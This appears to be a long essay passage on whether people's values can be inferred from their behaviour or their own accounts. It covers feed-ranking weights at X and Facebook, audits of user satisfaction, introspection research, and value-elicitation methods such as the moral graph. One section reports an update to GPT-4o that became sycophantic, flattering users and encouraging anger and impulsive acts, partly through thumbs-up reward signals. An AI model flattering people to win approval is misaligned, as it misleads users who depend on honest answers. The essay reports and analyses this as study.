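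The observers would have to predict more than the next visit. They would have to say what the volunteers would do if the stranger released them from the promise or the neighbours stopped looking at the list, and whether someone who missed a week because of flu would try to make up for it. If programs with no list of reasons and no text about promises got these answers right, a defender of participants' understanding would have to give up much of their position. If the programs failed even with a very full record, but succeeded once given the concept of a promise, that would support Winch and Taylor's claim about concepts.

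Even then, random assignment would ensure only that a volunteer had made a promise, not that the promise was why they came. Some might come because they had grown fond of the plants. The researchers could confidently compare the groups, but they would still have trouble saying what the visits meant to any one person.

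## Systems that learn from clicks and ratings

Companies that run social media feeds record far more behaviour than any experimenter could. They track what people click, share and linger over, and use this data to decide what to show them next. Like Samuelson, they mostly treat what people do as evidence of what they want. Researchers have asked some of these users directly what they want, and their answers often differ from what their clicks suggest.

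### How a feed turns predictions into a score

X, formerly Twitter, predicts what each user would do with each post. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a developer's guide to code that X recently published, describes a model that makes about sixty such predictions, including whether the user would like the post, reply to it or report it. The developer read the code with the help of AI, so some details may be wrong. X multiplies each prediction by a fixed weight and adds up the results. The weight is 0.5 for a like, 5 for a reply and −234 for a report, and each predicted second of viewing adds 0.004.

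Suppose the woman who visits the grave follows a travel writer, who doesn't follow her back. There is a 10 per cent chance that she will like the writer's latest photo and a 1 per cent chance that she will reply, and she will probably look at it for ten seconds. On these predictions alone, the photo scores

0.5 × 0.10 + 5 × 0.01 + 0.004 × 10 = 0.14.

A stranger's post insulting her village has only a 2 per cent chance of a like, but a 5 per cent chance of a reply, twenty seconds of viewing and a 0.05 per cent chance of a report:

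0.5 × 0.02 + 5 × 0.05 + 0.004 × 20 − 234 × 0.0005 ≈ 0.22.

X then multiplies the stranger's score by 0.75 because she doesn't follow him, which lowers it to about 0.17. The insult still ranks above the photo, mainly because she might answer it. X raises the weight on a reply from 5 to 20 for original posts by people who follow each other, so a friend's photo with the same predictions would score 0.29 and rank above the insult.

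X chooses the weights and has changed them. An earlier list, reproduced by Social Media Today, gave 13.5 for a reply and 0.5 for a like, so a reply counted 27 times as much as a like. It now normally counts ten times as much. The developer's guide says the weights partly allow for how common each action is, since a rare action would otherwise hardly affect the score. That is a sensible reason for a large weight, but it isn't evidence that people who reply to a post are glad to have seen it.

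We also can't tell from the published code what the system will predict. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm* points out that two different algorithms trained on the same data usually behave more alike than one algorithm trained on two sets of data. Finding out what people get from a feed requires looking at real feeds.

### What Twitter's users said they wanted

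Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, studied 806 American Twitter users in February 2023. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's ranking would have shown each participant. For comparison, the researchers collected the ten most recent tweets from the accounts that person followed. Participants then saw both sets mixed in random order and said, for each tweet, whether they wanted to be shown tweets like it.

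Twitter's own randomised tests had found that people spent more time on the platform with the ranked feed. But participants in the audit liked the ranked tweets only slightly better than the recent ones, by 0.06 standard deviations. They liked the ranked political tweets less than the recent political ones, by 0.18 standard deviations. The ranked political tweets were much angrier, by 0.75 standard deviations.

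Overall, Twitter's ranking did very slightly better than showing people the latest tweets, so the audit doesn't show that it gave them a feed they didn't want. But the results suggest that extra time on the platform is a poor guide to whether people want what they are seeing, especially when it is about politics. The participants were younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users in general, and rating twenty tweets in a survey is different from scrolling past them.

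The researchers also built a third feed for each person from the ten tweets that person said they most wanted to see. These feeds were less angry and less partisan than the ranked ones, almost entirely because they included fewer tweets from the other political side and less hostility towards the reader's own side. Hostility towards the other side was about as common as in the ranked feeds. Each third feed drew on only about twenty tweets, so there may have been few polite ones from opponents to choose from. Still, people's stated preferences aren't necessarily more high-minded than their clicks.

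In a newer audit, *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) asked people about their values instead of about particular posts. They studied the feeds of 715 Americans in September and October 2024. They used a psychologist's list of 19 basic values, including caring and tradition, and had a language model label the values each post expressed. The accounts people followed tended to express the values those people held, with an average correlation of 0.30. But the values that made X's ranking more likely to promote a post correlated at −0.15 with people's own. The mismatch was greater for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04, and slightly positive in a replication).

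Epstein and colleagues suggest that replies may be responsible. People mostly liked and reposted posts that fitted their values, but the posts they replied to fitted much less well. Someone may reply to a post because it offends her, and X may then show her more posts like it. This explanation is plausible, but the researchers haven't tested it causally. They had only 961 labelled likes, reposts and replies, from 149 people, and replies made up just 6.8 per cent of engagement.

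### One more potato chip

A company could make this kind of mistake even if it only wanted its users to be happy. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, compare such a company to a party host who sees that a guest has finished a bowl of potato chips and refills it. The guest may have been hoping someone would take the bowl away.

In their model, a user has an impulsive self and a considered self. After each item, there is a probability *p* that the impulsive self wants another, in which case the user carries on. Otherwise the considered self decides whether to stay. It has a probability *q* of still being interested after each item. While it is interested, an item is worth *v* to it on average, but takes up time that it could have spent on something worth *W*. Once it loses interest, it gets nothing from further items and still loses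 *W* on each one until the impulsive self lets go. On average, if the user visits at all,

items viewed = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

net benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p).

If *v* is 2 and *W* is 1, three feeds might compare like this:

| | q | p | Items viewed | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original feed | 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| More tempting feed | 0.8 | 0.75 | 8 | 2 |
| More interesting feed | 0.875 | 0 | 8 | 8 |

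The second and third feeds both raise the number of items from five to eight, but one makes the user worse off and the other better off. A company that measured only the length of her visits couldn't tell which it had built. If it kept making the feed more tempting, her visits would grow to ten items, at which point she would get no benefit from them. If it went any further, she would stop visiting, even though her long visits had made her look like one of the company's happiest users.

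Other behaviour could help distinguish the two feeds. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest looking at how many people come back, and whether they leave as soon as the app suggests a break. They add that before drawing conclusions from a feature like this, a designer needs some idea of how it affects people, which the data alone can't provide.

The model also makes a normative assumption of the kind Armstrong and Mindermann described, that the considered self's preferences are the user's real ones. This seems right for the potato chips. It is less obviously right for a man who thinks, whenever he reflects on it, that he should be reading about tax policy, but who spends the happiest half-hour of his day watching videos of dogs. When he reflects, he may just be judging his pleasures too strictly.

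### Facebook's points for meaningful interaction

In 2018, Facebook tried to rely less on time spent as a measure. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said research showed that watching videos passively was worse for people's well-being than interacting with others. The company would therefore favour "meaningful social interactions". He expected people to spend less time on Facebook but get more out of it.

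Hagey and Horwitz (2021), in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, used internal documents to report how Facebook scored interactions between users. A like was worth one point, an emoji reaction or a reshare without text was worth five, and a significant comment was worth thirty. Facebook also multiplied the points according to whether the people involved were friends, strangers or members of the same group.

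In tests that August, people spent less time on Facebook, comments declined more slowly, and the number of daily users mostly improved. According to one memo, users found posts from people close to them more meaningful than posts from distant acquaintances. But when Facebook surveyed users that summer, many said their feeds had got worse.

That autumn, the head of the publisher BuzzFeed complained to Facebook that its most divisive posts were doing best. He cited "21 Things That Almost All White People are Guilty of Saying", which had received 16,000 comments, many of them attacking BuzzFeed or arguing about race. A political party in Poland told Facebook that the change had led it to shift its posts from about half negative to 80 per cent negative. Facebook's data scientists concluded that giving so much weight to reshares had amplified angry voices.

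According to Hagey and Horwitz, the points depended on what people did and with whom, but not on what they meant by it. Friends consoling someone whose dog has died and friends quarrelling under a post about race are both leaving comments. The points also changed what people posted, because publishers and political parties learned what scored well and produced more of it. The woman's neighbours might likewise make more visits if the parish began to publish a list of them.

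People still disagree about Facebook's motives and how much harm the change did. Comments and reshares had been falling throughout 2017, and staff feared that users would leave, so concern for users' well-being wasn't the only reason for the change. A Facebook spokesman said that a ranking change wasn't the source of the world's divisions, some of which had been growing for decades. That is surely true, but the data scientists were making a narrower accusation. The evidence against Facebook may also be biased, since BuzzFeed had lost traffic because of the change and the Polish figure is one party's estimate of its own conduct.

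Facebook's own tests provide better evidence. In them, false content spread less when the company gave less weight to predicted comments and reshares further down the chain. In 2020, Facebook made this change for posts about health and civic matters. According to an internal memo, Zuckerberg wouldn't extend it more widely if that caused a material loss of "meaningful social interactions", which by then meant the points.

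### A thumbs-up for flattery

People who press a thumbs-up button are at least trying to say that they liked something. OpenAI used these ratings in an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. It began to withdraw the update within days because the model's answers had become too agreeable. They flattered people, encouraged their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update that made GPT‑4o too flattering. OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals, and the update added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also changed how the model used its memory of past conversations, among other things. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. The company's early assessment was that together they had weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping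 flattery in check. It said that users' ratings sometimes favour agreeable answers and had probably made the problem worse. OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, had said that the company "focused too much on short-term feedback".

OpenAI gave no figures for how much each change contributed, so we can't say that the thumbs ratings alone caused the flattery. But they could plausibly have encouraged it. Suppose the woman asks ChatGPT whether ten years of Sundays are enough, and it tells her that she is a wonderful daughter and has nothing to feel guilty about. She might press thumbs-up because she thinks this is true or because she badly wanted to hear it, and OpenAI would receive the same rating either way.

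Before the release, OpenAI had also tried the update on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some of its expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released the update because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision. The testers had talked with the model and judged what it said to them, which is something like taking the participant's standpoint. I wouldn't make too much of this, because their concerns were mostly about tone and style, and OpenAI doesn't say how often testers have the same feeling about updates that turn out fine.

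### Better models of behaviour

A defender of learning from behaviour could say that these companies used crude measures. Someone who always answers rude letters, for example, may not enjoy them. Following an account and reposting are also behaviour, and in Epstein's audit both matched people's stated values reasonably well. On this view, companies should keep learning from behaviour but get better at interpreting it.

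In *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value*, Milli, Belli and Hardt (2020) tried to infer the value of notifications that Twitter sent to millions of people, such as "Users A, B, C just liked User Z's tweet". They treated that value as hidden and each user action as evidence about it. To connect the two, they needed an *anchor*, an action whose relation to value they could take as known. They chose the "See less often" button and assumed that nobody pressed it on a notification they valued.

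It follows from this assumption that, among notifications a user has clicked on,

share not valued = (share where the user pressed the button) / (chance of pressing it on a clicked notification that the user doesn't value).

Suppose people press the button on 1.2 per cent of the notifications they click. If they press it on 2 per cent of the notifications they don't value, clicked or not, then they didn't value 60 per cent of the ones they clicked, and a click looks like a bad sign. But people often click on a notification to find out what it is before deciding that they want fewer like it, so they may press the button more often on unwanted notifications they have clicked. If they press it on 4 per cent of those, the share of clicked notifications they didn't value falls to 30 per cent, and a click looks like a good sign.

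These figures are invented, but the same thing happened with the real data. In a model that ignored this habit, a click lowered the chance that the user valued the notification from an assumed 50 per cent to 32 per cent. In a model that allowed for the habit, a click implied a 65 per cent chance. A reply implied a 93 per cent chance.

This supports the defender, since a better account of why people click completely changed the conclusion. But the better account didn't come from the clicks alone. Milli and colleagues preferred the second model partly because its results were closer to what they expected, and they didn't check those results by asking users what they valued. They also assumed that nobody valued any of the notifications Twitter sent at random. The 93 per cent for replies is hard to accept without such a check because, as they acknowledge, people also reply out of anger.

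Choosing the anchor also took some understanding. Milli and colleagues considered using likes, but people sometimes like a tweet to bookmark it or to end a conversation politely. Someone who doesn't know about the second use will count those likes as approval. An observer could probably discover this use by reading enough conversations and noticing that they stop after the like, much as Davidson's interpreter learns a word. But the observer would need the conversations as well as the likes, and would have to know what a polite ending is.

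### Wanting to see something, and why

A platform that showed people exactly what they would choose to see after thinking about it would satisfy their considered preferences, and that may be enough for a feed. But the platform still might not represent what anything in the feed meant to them.

For example, the parish posts a photo of the churchyard with a notice that the gate will be locked next Sunday. As in the Twitter audit, the platform asks the woman whether she wants to be shown posts like this one. She says yes, and the platform records a 1, whether she is grieving, keeping her promise or worried about her standing.

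The word "like" is the difficulty, because what makes two posts alike depends on why she wants to see them. Winch similarly said that what counts as praying depends on the religion. If she is grieving, she may want more photos of the place. If she is keeping a promise, she needs to know about locked gates. If she is worried about her standing, she wants to see whatever her neighbours have seen. The platform could ask her about more posts and learn which photos and notices she prefers, but it would not be learning why she wants to see them.

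The 19 values in Epstein's audit come closer to her reasons because they have names she could recognise. A program might find that she responds to posts about tradition and caring. But both words fit all three explanations fairly well, and we can't learn from either what she thinks a daughter owes her father. Some researchers would go further and replace engagement metrics with thick descriptions of what people value.

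Suppose a firm offers to put flowers on graves every Sunday for a small fee and send the family a photo. The platform has to decide whether to show her the firm's advertisement. If she visits her father's grave because she feels close to him there, the service is no use to her. If she goes to be seen, it is of little use, since the neighbours would see the flowers but not her. If she goes because she promised, she may not know whether she wants the service until she has thought about whether paying someone else to go would keep the promise.

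## Asking people and interpreting what they say

The obvious way to find out whether the woman would want a firm to put flowers on her father's grave is to ask her what her visits are for. If she mentions the promise, the people who run the platform will learn of a reason that nobody had listed as a feature, and they can look for signs of it in what she does next. But she may sincerely give the wrong reason, and psychologists have shown how easily people do this.

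### Sincere mistakes

Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, made the classic case against trusting people's explanations of their own behaviour. In their most famous example, shoppers picked the best of four identical pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. When the experimenters asked why, none of them mentioned position, and nearly all denied that it had affected their choice when someone suggested it.

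Nisbett and Wilson also collected other people's experiments. In one, people wrote essays arguing against their own opinions. Those who believed they had freely chosen to write them moved towards the view they had defended, but said they had held it a week earlier, although their answers at the time had been different. Similarly, a woman who first went to the churchyard because of the neighbours might come to grieve more over the years, and then remember having gone out of grief from the start.

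In another experiment, people who were afraid of snakes looked at pictures of them while listening to sounds they believed were their own heartbeat, which stayed calm. Afterwards they went closer to a live boa constrictor than people who knew that the sounds weren't their heartbeat. But when the experimenters asked how frightened they were of snakes, their answers showed no sign of the change.

Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explaining their own behaviour usually report what would plausibly make someone act that way, rather than recalling what moved them. These explanations tend to be right when the real cause is easy to notice and seems plausible. Even then, in Nisbett and Wilson's view, people are right because their theory happens to fit, not because they have introspected.

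Some of the evidence for Nisbett and Wilson's general claim was thin. They suspected that people's stated motives in the experiments under review bore little relation to their behaviour, and asked the researchers for the correlations. Only three replied that they still had the data, and all three correlations were close to zero. Critics later reanalysed one of Nisbett's follow-up experiments and found signs that people did have some access to the causes of their judgements.

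In 2005, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues reported a stranger result, which they called choice blindness. The researchers showed people pairs of photographs of women's faces, asked which was more attractive, then handed over the chosen photograph and asked for the reasons. In some rounds they used a conjuror's trick to hand over the other photograph instead. People noticed no more than about a quarter of the swaps. The rest of the time, they gave reasons for choosing a face they had turned down. One man said he liked earrings, though the woman he had actually chosen wasn't wearing any.

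Johansson, Hall and colleagues returned to such explanations a year later in *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know* (2006). They remarked that Nisbett and Wilson's article might be the most cited in the recent history of consciousness studies, yet nobody was running a programme of experiments that continued it. In their own experiment, the man with the photograph was wrong about what he had chosen, which is in one way more worrying than the shoppers' mistake about why they chose their stockings.

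### What a wrong reason can show

A shopper who says she chose the last pair of stockings for its finer knit is wrong about the cause, which was the pair's position on the table. But her answer shows that she was trying to judge quality, and that she thinks quality depends on knit rather than position. An observer who knew only about the effect of position could predict her choice without realising that she was trying to pick good stockings. Similarly, if the woman says "I go because I promised", she may be wrong about whether she would keep going if the neighbours moved away, but she has probably told us how she would feel about missing a Sunday.

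*Telling Just What We Know* (2025) defends introspection in a related way. It argues that sceptics have confused the psychological causes of a decision with the process of deciding, and that introspection can be reliable about the process without revealing the causes. On this view, a shopper might accurately report that she compared the knits without knowing why she preferred the last pair. That seems right, but someone who asks the woman why she visits usually wants to know both what she thinks about on the way and whether those thoughts affect her decision to go.

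If Nisbett and Wilson are right, people also draw their explanations from general ideas about what makes people do things, many of them shared with their neighbours. The woman's explanation may then be better evidence of what counts as a reason in her village than of what motivates her, since many of her neighbours could have given the same explanation for her. An anthropologist could learn a lot about promises from a hundred such explanations, even if they were all false.

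The reply works less well for choice blindness. The man who liked earrings wasn't reporting how he had understood his choice, because he had chosen somebody else. He may have understood it that way afterwards, but only because somebody asked him.

These experiments mostly concern quick judgements about things that matter little to the people making them, whereas the woman has had ten years to think about her Sundays. A deathbed promise is also a very noticeable and plausible cause, so by Nisbett and Wilson's account, she will probably cite it if it is why she goes. But she may also cite it if she goes because of the neighbours, since a promise is just as plausible and easier to admit to.

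How much her word should count also depends on what she is asked. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles for the people whose judgements developers use to train language models. They may extend the designers' judgement, provide evidence about some fact, or have authority. The woman's account of why she went last Sunday is evidence, and her sister might have better evidence. She has something closer to authority over whether she goes next Sunday. Her sister can argue with that decision, but can't overrule it by showing that people are bad at introspection.

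### An interview about values

Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, devised a way of interviewing people that focuses less on causes. Building on Taylor's work on strong evaluation, they define a value as a criterion that someone uses in choosing and that isn't merely instrumental. Suppose you want a restaurant that is open and where you can talk intimately with a dear friend. Only the second criterion is a value, because it concerns something you cherish, while the first just makes dinner possible.

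To make this precise enough for a computer, they define a value as a set of things that a person pays attention to together when making a certain kind of choice, and that the person regards as part of living well. The interview then goes as follows:

1. The participant picks one of three questions that someone might put to a chatbot. A Christian girl asks whether to have an abortion, a parent asks how to make a ten-year-old do his homework, or someone asks what weapons the rioters of 6 January 2021 used. The participant says what the chatbot should consider in its answer.
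2. GPT-4, the language model conducting the interview, asks what the participant pays attention to in similar choices. If the participant offers a slogan, it may ask what good thing the slogan protects, when the participant last lived by it, or what someone they admire would look for.
3. It checks that each item matters to the participant for its own sake.
4. It writes a "values card" with a title, a short summary and a list of these items, which the participant can edit until satisfied.

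The lists show differences that a single word would hide. Three of the cards could all be called honesty. On one, a person attends to doubts about the claim they are making. On another, they look for phrasings that the listener won't misunderstand. On the third, they notice bodily feelings that show whether they fully endorse what they are saying. A questionnaire on how much people value honesty would have treated people with these three values as agreeing. Taylor makes a similar complaint about questionnaires on free speech.

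The woman might produce a card called "Keeping faith", which lists what she attends to, such as what she told her father she would do and whether she has really come to see him or only stopped at the gate. That would describe a promise far better than an on/off variable. But if she visits him to protect her standing, the interview could easily miss that motive. She would probably regard her standing as merely useful, so the third step would remove it and leave her with a card about her father. The method is meant to find values that people would want a machine to follow, not their reasons for acting.

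Klingefjord and colleagues argue that a value of this kind is hard to fake, because someone has to have lived by it to know what it makes them notice. That may be true of a person repeating a politician's slogan. The argument is less convincing about sincere mistakes, because people could believe they attend to something only because they think a decent person would. Nobody watched the participants make real choices to see whether they used the criteria on their cards.

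### From cards to a graph

Klingefjord and colleagues then linked the cards in a "moral graph". Each link goes from one value to another that participants judge to be wiser in a given context. A value is wiser in this sense if someone who learned to choose by it would no longer need the old one, because the new value clarifies what was important about the old one or balances it against something else that matters. The researchers didn't want to count votes for each value, because people's values depend on their circumstances and improve as they learn.

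People find it hard to judge in the abstract whether moving from one value to another makes someone wiser. GPT-4 therefore wrote short stories about an imaginary person who made such a move, including what the person had learned. Each participant read three stories and said whether the person had become wiser. If a majority agreed, the link between the two values went into the graph.

Klingefjord and colleagues then rank the values in the graph with PageRank, the algorithm that Google first used to rank web pages. A value's score depends on which values it improves on, as well as on how many. Suppose participants compare three ways of honouring the dead: "being there every Sunday", "doing what I told him I would", and "remembering him in a way that leaves room for the living". They judge the second wiser than the first, and the third wiser than the second. If we counted links, the second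 and third values would tie with one each. With its usual settings, PageRank gives the three values about 0.18, 0.34 and 0.47, because the third also inherits some of the support for the second. This assumes that people who accept both comparisons would also judge the third value wiser than the first, and the researchers admit that they have tested this only a little.

They tried the process on 500 Americans, representative of the country by age, sex and political affiliation. OpenAI paid for the trial, according to *OpenAI x DFT*, the Meaning Alignment Institute's first report on it. Participants took a median of 15 minutes, and 97 per cent of them ended up with a card. The final graph had 85 values and 100 links.

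About 89 per cent of participants felt that the process represented them well, and the same share thought their own value had a fair place in the graph, whether or not others had found a wiser value. People who began with slogans felt as well represented as those who didn't. On every relevant question, participants rated the process more highly than similar samples rated a rival method, in which people submit and vote on statements about how an AI should behave.

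Other results are harder to interpret. Klingefjord and colleagues wanted values that applied beyond the question that prompted them, so they showed participants a mix of cards from all three questions. People chose cards written for their own question 38.2 per cent of the time and those written for other questions 38.3 per cent of the time. The researchers took this as evidence that the values generalise, but we would expect the same result if many cards were too broad for anyone to object to in any context.

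In 60 conversations, participants mentioned having had or considered an abortion. The value they expressed most often, "Informed Autonomy", rose in the PageRank order as more links were added, but fell slightly in a simple count of votes. This gives some support to the idea that the graph can be used to recognise experience without anyone naming the experts in advance. But the result concerns a single value, which came from 22 per cent of those conversations.

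The graph contained only one small cycle, where following the "wiser" links leads back to the starting value. That would be impressive if participants had been free to judge every pair of values in both directions, but GPT-4 chose which values to pair and wrote each story to make the move sound like a gain in wisdom. Klingefjord and colleagues say that more work is needed on how far a convincing story can sway people. A direct test would show half the participants a story running the other way. If most of them also agreed that the person in the reversed story had grown wiser, the links would be better evidence of GPT-4's storytelling skill than of anyone's values.

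### When choices and reasons disagree

Another safeguard against misreporting is to record both what people do and what they say about it, and look for conflicts. *Value Preferences Estimation and Disambiguation in Hybrid Participatory Systems* (Liscio, Siebert and colleagues, 2024) uses a 2020 survey in which the Dutch municipality of Súdwest-Fryslân asked people about its energy policy. The 1,376 participants each divided 100 points among six options, such as letting the municipality take the lead or letting residents organise things themselves. They could also write their reasons, and 876 did so at least once.

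Human annotators had marked which values each of the 3,229 written reasons mentioned. Liscio and colleagues focused on the five most common values and tried to work out how each participant ranked them. Their simplest method uses only the participant's choices. A table lists which values each option serves, and a value's score is the total points the participant gave to the options that serve it.

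Suppose a resident gives 50 points to letting residents organise things themselves, 30 to leaving it to the market, and 20 to generating energy on a large scale in a few places. She explains only the first of these choices, and mentions only self-determination. Using Liscio and colleagues' table, the scores are:

| Value | From her choices | After her written reason |
|---|---|---|
| Cost-effectiveness | 100 | 50 |
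| Leadership | 80 | 30 |
| Cooperation | 80 | 30 |
| Nature and landscape | 70 | 20 |
| Self-determination | 50 | 50 |

Her choices put self-determination last, though it is the only value she wrote about. The combined method gives priority to what she wrote. It assumes that the table was wrong about her and that the first option serves none of the four values she left out, so each of them loses 50 points. Self-determination then ties with cost-effectiveness, and the method ranks self-determination higher because she mentioned it.

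Liscio and colleagues justify this with the philosopher Samuel Scheffler's idea that valuing something involves treating it as a source of reasons when we deliberate. If people weigh their values before choosing, the values that counted should appear in their explanations. But if someone spread her points in ten seconds and thought of a respectable reason afterwards, her explanation would mislead the researchers about which values shaped her choice, much as Nisbett and Wilson would expect.

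To test the methods, two evaluators read a sample of participants' choices and reasons and compared pairs of values for each person. Where the evaluators agreed with each other, the combined method matched them 2.64 times as often as the method that used choices alone. This is limited support for asking people, because the choices-only method was fairly easy to beat. The table counted cost-effectiveness as relevant to all six options, so that method ranked it first for everyone, however they spent their points. The evaluators had also read the written reasons, so a method that used the same text was likely to agree with them. Using the reasons alone worked nearly as well as combining them with the choices.

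The evaluators agreed on only 45 per cent of the 269 comparisons they both made, even though they read the same words. Nobody asked the participants which ranking was right, though Liscio and colleagues say that consulting them would be the most effective check.

They also proposed going back to the people whose choices and reasons conflicted most. In a simulation using the existing annotations, this improved the estimates no faster than picking people at random. Some of the largest apparent conflicts came from people who had written very little, and the procedure tended to pick them. A ranking based on a few words consists mostly of ties, so it looks very different from a full ranking based on choices.

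The same problem arises when someone doesn't mention a value, because the method treats that value as if it didn't matter to that choice. If the woman wrote only "I promised him" on a form, the method would treat her love for her father as playing no part in the visits, though she may have left it out because she thought it was obvious.

### Thick models of value

In *Full-Stack Alignment*, Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) argue for *thick models of value*, a family of methods like the moral graph. They object to representing what people care about as preferences, and to the more recent practice of simply writing values down in ordinary language.

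They say that preferences mix values with addictions, passing fads and social pressure. Like de Font-Reaulx, they complain that a preference ranking leaves out people's reasons. A man who puts his career before his family has the same ranking whether he is ambitious or afraid of what his colleagues would think. Some economists try to remove choices that people made without enough information or under the influence of an addiction. But to decide which choices to remove, these economists need some view of what is good for people, which they can't get from the ranking.

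People can give reasons in ordinary language, but their words can leave unclear what they mean. AI companies now write lists of principles for their models, such as "be helpful". Edelman and colleagues imagine a student who asks a chatbot for the answers to a take-home exam. The chatbot could help by giving the answers, by refusing so that the student learns something, or by explaining the ideas without the answers. The word "helpful" doesn't settle which it should do. When companies ask the public for principles, they also collect slogans, which may express a person's considered view or only their political side.

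Their other objection to free text also applies to interviews. In a long conversation, a chatbot may suggest a value and the user may go along with it. It is then hard to tell which values the user would have named without help. The moral graph seems open to this objection too, since GPT-4 wrote the cards and the participants approved them, although they could edit the wording.

A thick model is supposed to avoid these problems by restricting what can count as a value, without saying which values people should hold. Edelman and colleagues compare this to a grammar, which constrains sentences but leaves people free to say what they like. They describe four kinds of restriction, which a model can combine:

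- It may limit what values are about, as the moral graph does by excluding merely instrumental criteria.
- It may require a link to a real practice, so that a rule counts as a norm only if a community accepts it.
- It may apply a basic test of fitness, such as whether people could justify a principle to one another.
- It may require each new value to improve on an old one, for example by correcting an omission.

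The last of these could record the woman's change of mind as a correction, which a ranking couldn't do when she decided that ten years of Sundays were enough. Her sister could then dispute the reason for the correction, as she couldn't with a change of taste.

The comparison with grammar may suggest too much neutrality, though. In some villages a good reputation is part of living well, and a person would be ashamed to treat it as a mere means. An interviewer who assumed that reputation was instrumental would reject one of such a village's values on what looked like a technicality. The items on a values card are also still text. Restricting their form may reduce the number of ways to read them, but someone or something still has to decide whether a given answer to the student "affirms her autonomy".

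In a table comparing the three approaches, Edelman and colleagues describe thick models as "still mostly theoretical" and list few existing implementations. Their main worked example is the moral graph, which three of the paper's leading contributors created.

### Assumptions from other people's words

Interviewers can't talk to everyone about everything, so several researchers hope to use what people have already written. Language models learn from huge amounts of text in which people explain themselves, make excuses and criticise one another. Stuart Armstrong has suggested that this text could supply the normative assumptions that he and Mindermann proved can't come from behaviour alone.

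The AI researcher Stuart Russell doubted that the theorem mattered much in practice, because anybody could tell that Garry Kasparov was trying to win when he beat the computer Deep Blue in a game in 1997. Armstrong replied that we can tell because we know the context. The world champion was playing in public, with $700,000 at stake. If Kasparov were playing his young daughter at home for 700,000 Monopoly dollars, he probably wouldn't play the strongest chess he could. Both kinds of money are coloured paper, so a program given only the moves and the paper would have no reason to treat the games differently. A language model, by contrast, is trained on text that contains plenty of this kind of context.

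Text is also behaviour, so the theorem still holds. However much text we add, some contrived explanation of why the woman walks to the churchyard would still fit all of it.

But unlike people's walks, many of their sentences describe how people distinguish a wish from a mistake. People write that someone forgot, gave in, didn't mean it or would never forgive himself. A program can use these descriptions as its assumptions about what counts as a lapse. Its designers would still be choosing to trust ordinary human judgement, but they would no longer have to write it down themselves.

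Critics question whether a model that uses "flourishing" fluently means the same thing by it as we do. Others dismiss this worry because they think a model can't predict so much text without learning a good deal about the world it describes. A more ordinary difficulty is that most of the text comes from people who have never been to the woman's village. Suppose she says, "I couldn't look him in the face if I missed a week." A model trained on many advice columns might interpret this as a sign that she is having trouble accepting his death. But in her village, everybody might talk about the dead this way, and she might mean little more than "I'd rather not miss one."

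An assumption that works for most people could therefore hide what is unusual about her. A model could prompt her to explain what she meant, as an ethnographer would, but its interpretation would then depend on her own account again, as well as on other people's.

### Thick description by machine

*Meaning Is Not A Metric* (Kommers, Antoniak et al., 2025) proposes using language models to produce thick description, in Geertz's sense, for very large numbers of people. A music service can record which songs someone skips, but not whether they are working or having friends round, or whether they like a song for its beat or its words. The paper argues that better measurements of the same kind won't solve this, because standard measurements work by leaving out the context that gives an act its meaning. In the past, only people could put that context into words, and no company could employ enough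 anthropologists to describe all its users.

The most concrete proposal from Kommers and colleagues builds on qualitative coding, a procedure from social science. For example, a researcher looking for signs of distress in social media posts writes a detailed description of what to look for and a scale, perhaps from 0 for "not present" to 3 for "highly present". Trained assistants then score each post. Each study needs its own description, which an expert has to write. Kommers and colleagues suggest that a language model could write a description for each new situation and apply it, with professional human coders checking a sample.

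They set out five challenges for anyone who tries this:

1. Meaning depends on context, and no standard list of facts such as country, language and religion will supply enough of it.
2. The same act can have several legitimate interpretations, so a system shouldn't force them into one.
3. A good interpretation needs both the view of the people who live with a practice and the distance of someone who studies it. (Here they draw on Geertz's experience-near and experience-distant concepts.)
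4. What something means to people is a different question from how meaningful they find it. Psychologists' surveys usually ask the second.
5. Meanings change as people discuss them, and a system that describes meanings will take part in the discussion.

The fourth challenge causes trouble for their own proposal. If a platform passed on only the scores from 0 to 3, without the descriptions, it would be back to measuring how much. In the churchyard case, the woman and her sister might both score 3 for "duty to the dead" while disagreeing completely about what that duty requires. Kommers and colleagues accept that systems would have to turn descriptions into a usable form without losing what made them useful, and treat this as an open problem.

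Their position paper doesn't test how good such descriptions would be, but an earlier experiment suggests what a test might involve. In 2022 Anders Munk, Asger Olesen and Mathieu Jacomy built the Thick Machine, a neural network trained on 175,000 Facebook comments to predict which emoji reaction went with each one. They also had people play against it. The machine and the players both got about 51 per cent right, and they tended to fail in the same places.

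Munk and his colleagues noticed that their network did well on comments that could hardly be taken in more than one way. They used its failures to find ambiguous comments for an anthropologist to read closely, which seems a sensible division of labour. They didn't claim that the network understood anybody. A current language model might well score higher than their network, which is old by the standards of the field, but a higher score would show only that the model could predict a click. An "angry" reaction to a post about a closed churchyard could express anger at the parish or sympathy with the mourners, and a prediction of "angry" would be correct in both cases.

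A test of interpretation would have to compare the machine's description with something better than an emoji. The professional coders Kommers and colleagues have in mind could say whether a description was competent, but they would be judging other people's meanings from a text, as the evaluators in the Dutch energy study did. The participants in the moral graph trial judged their own cards and mostly approved of them, but people may approve of a description because it flatters them.

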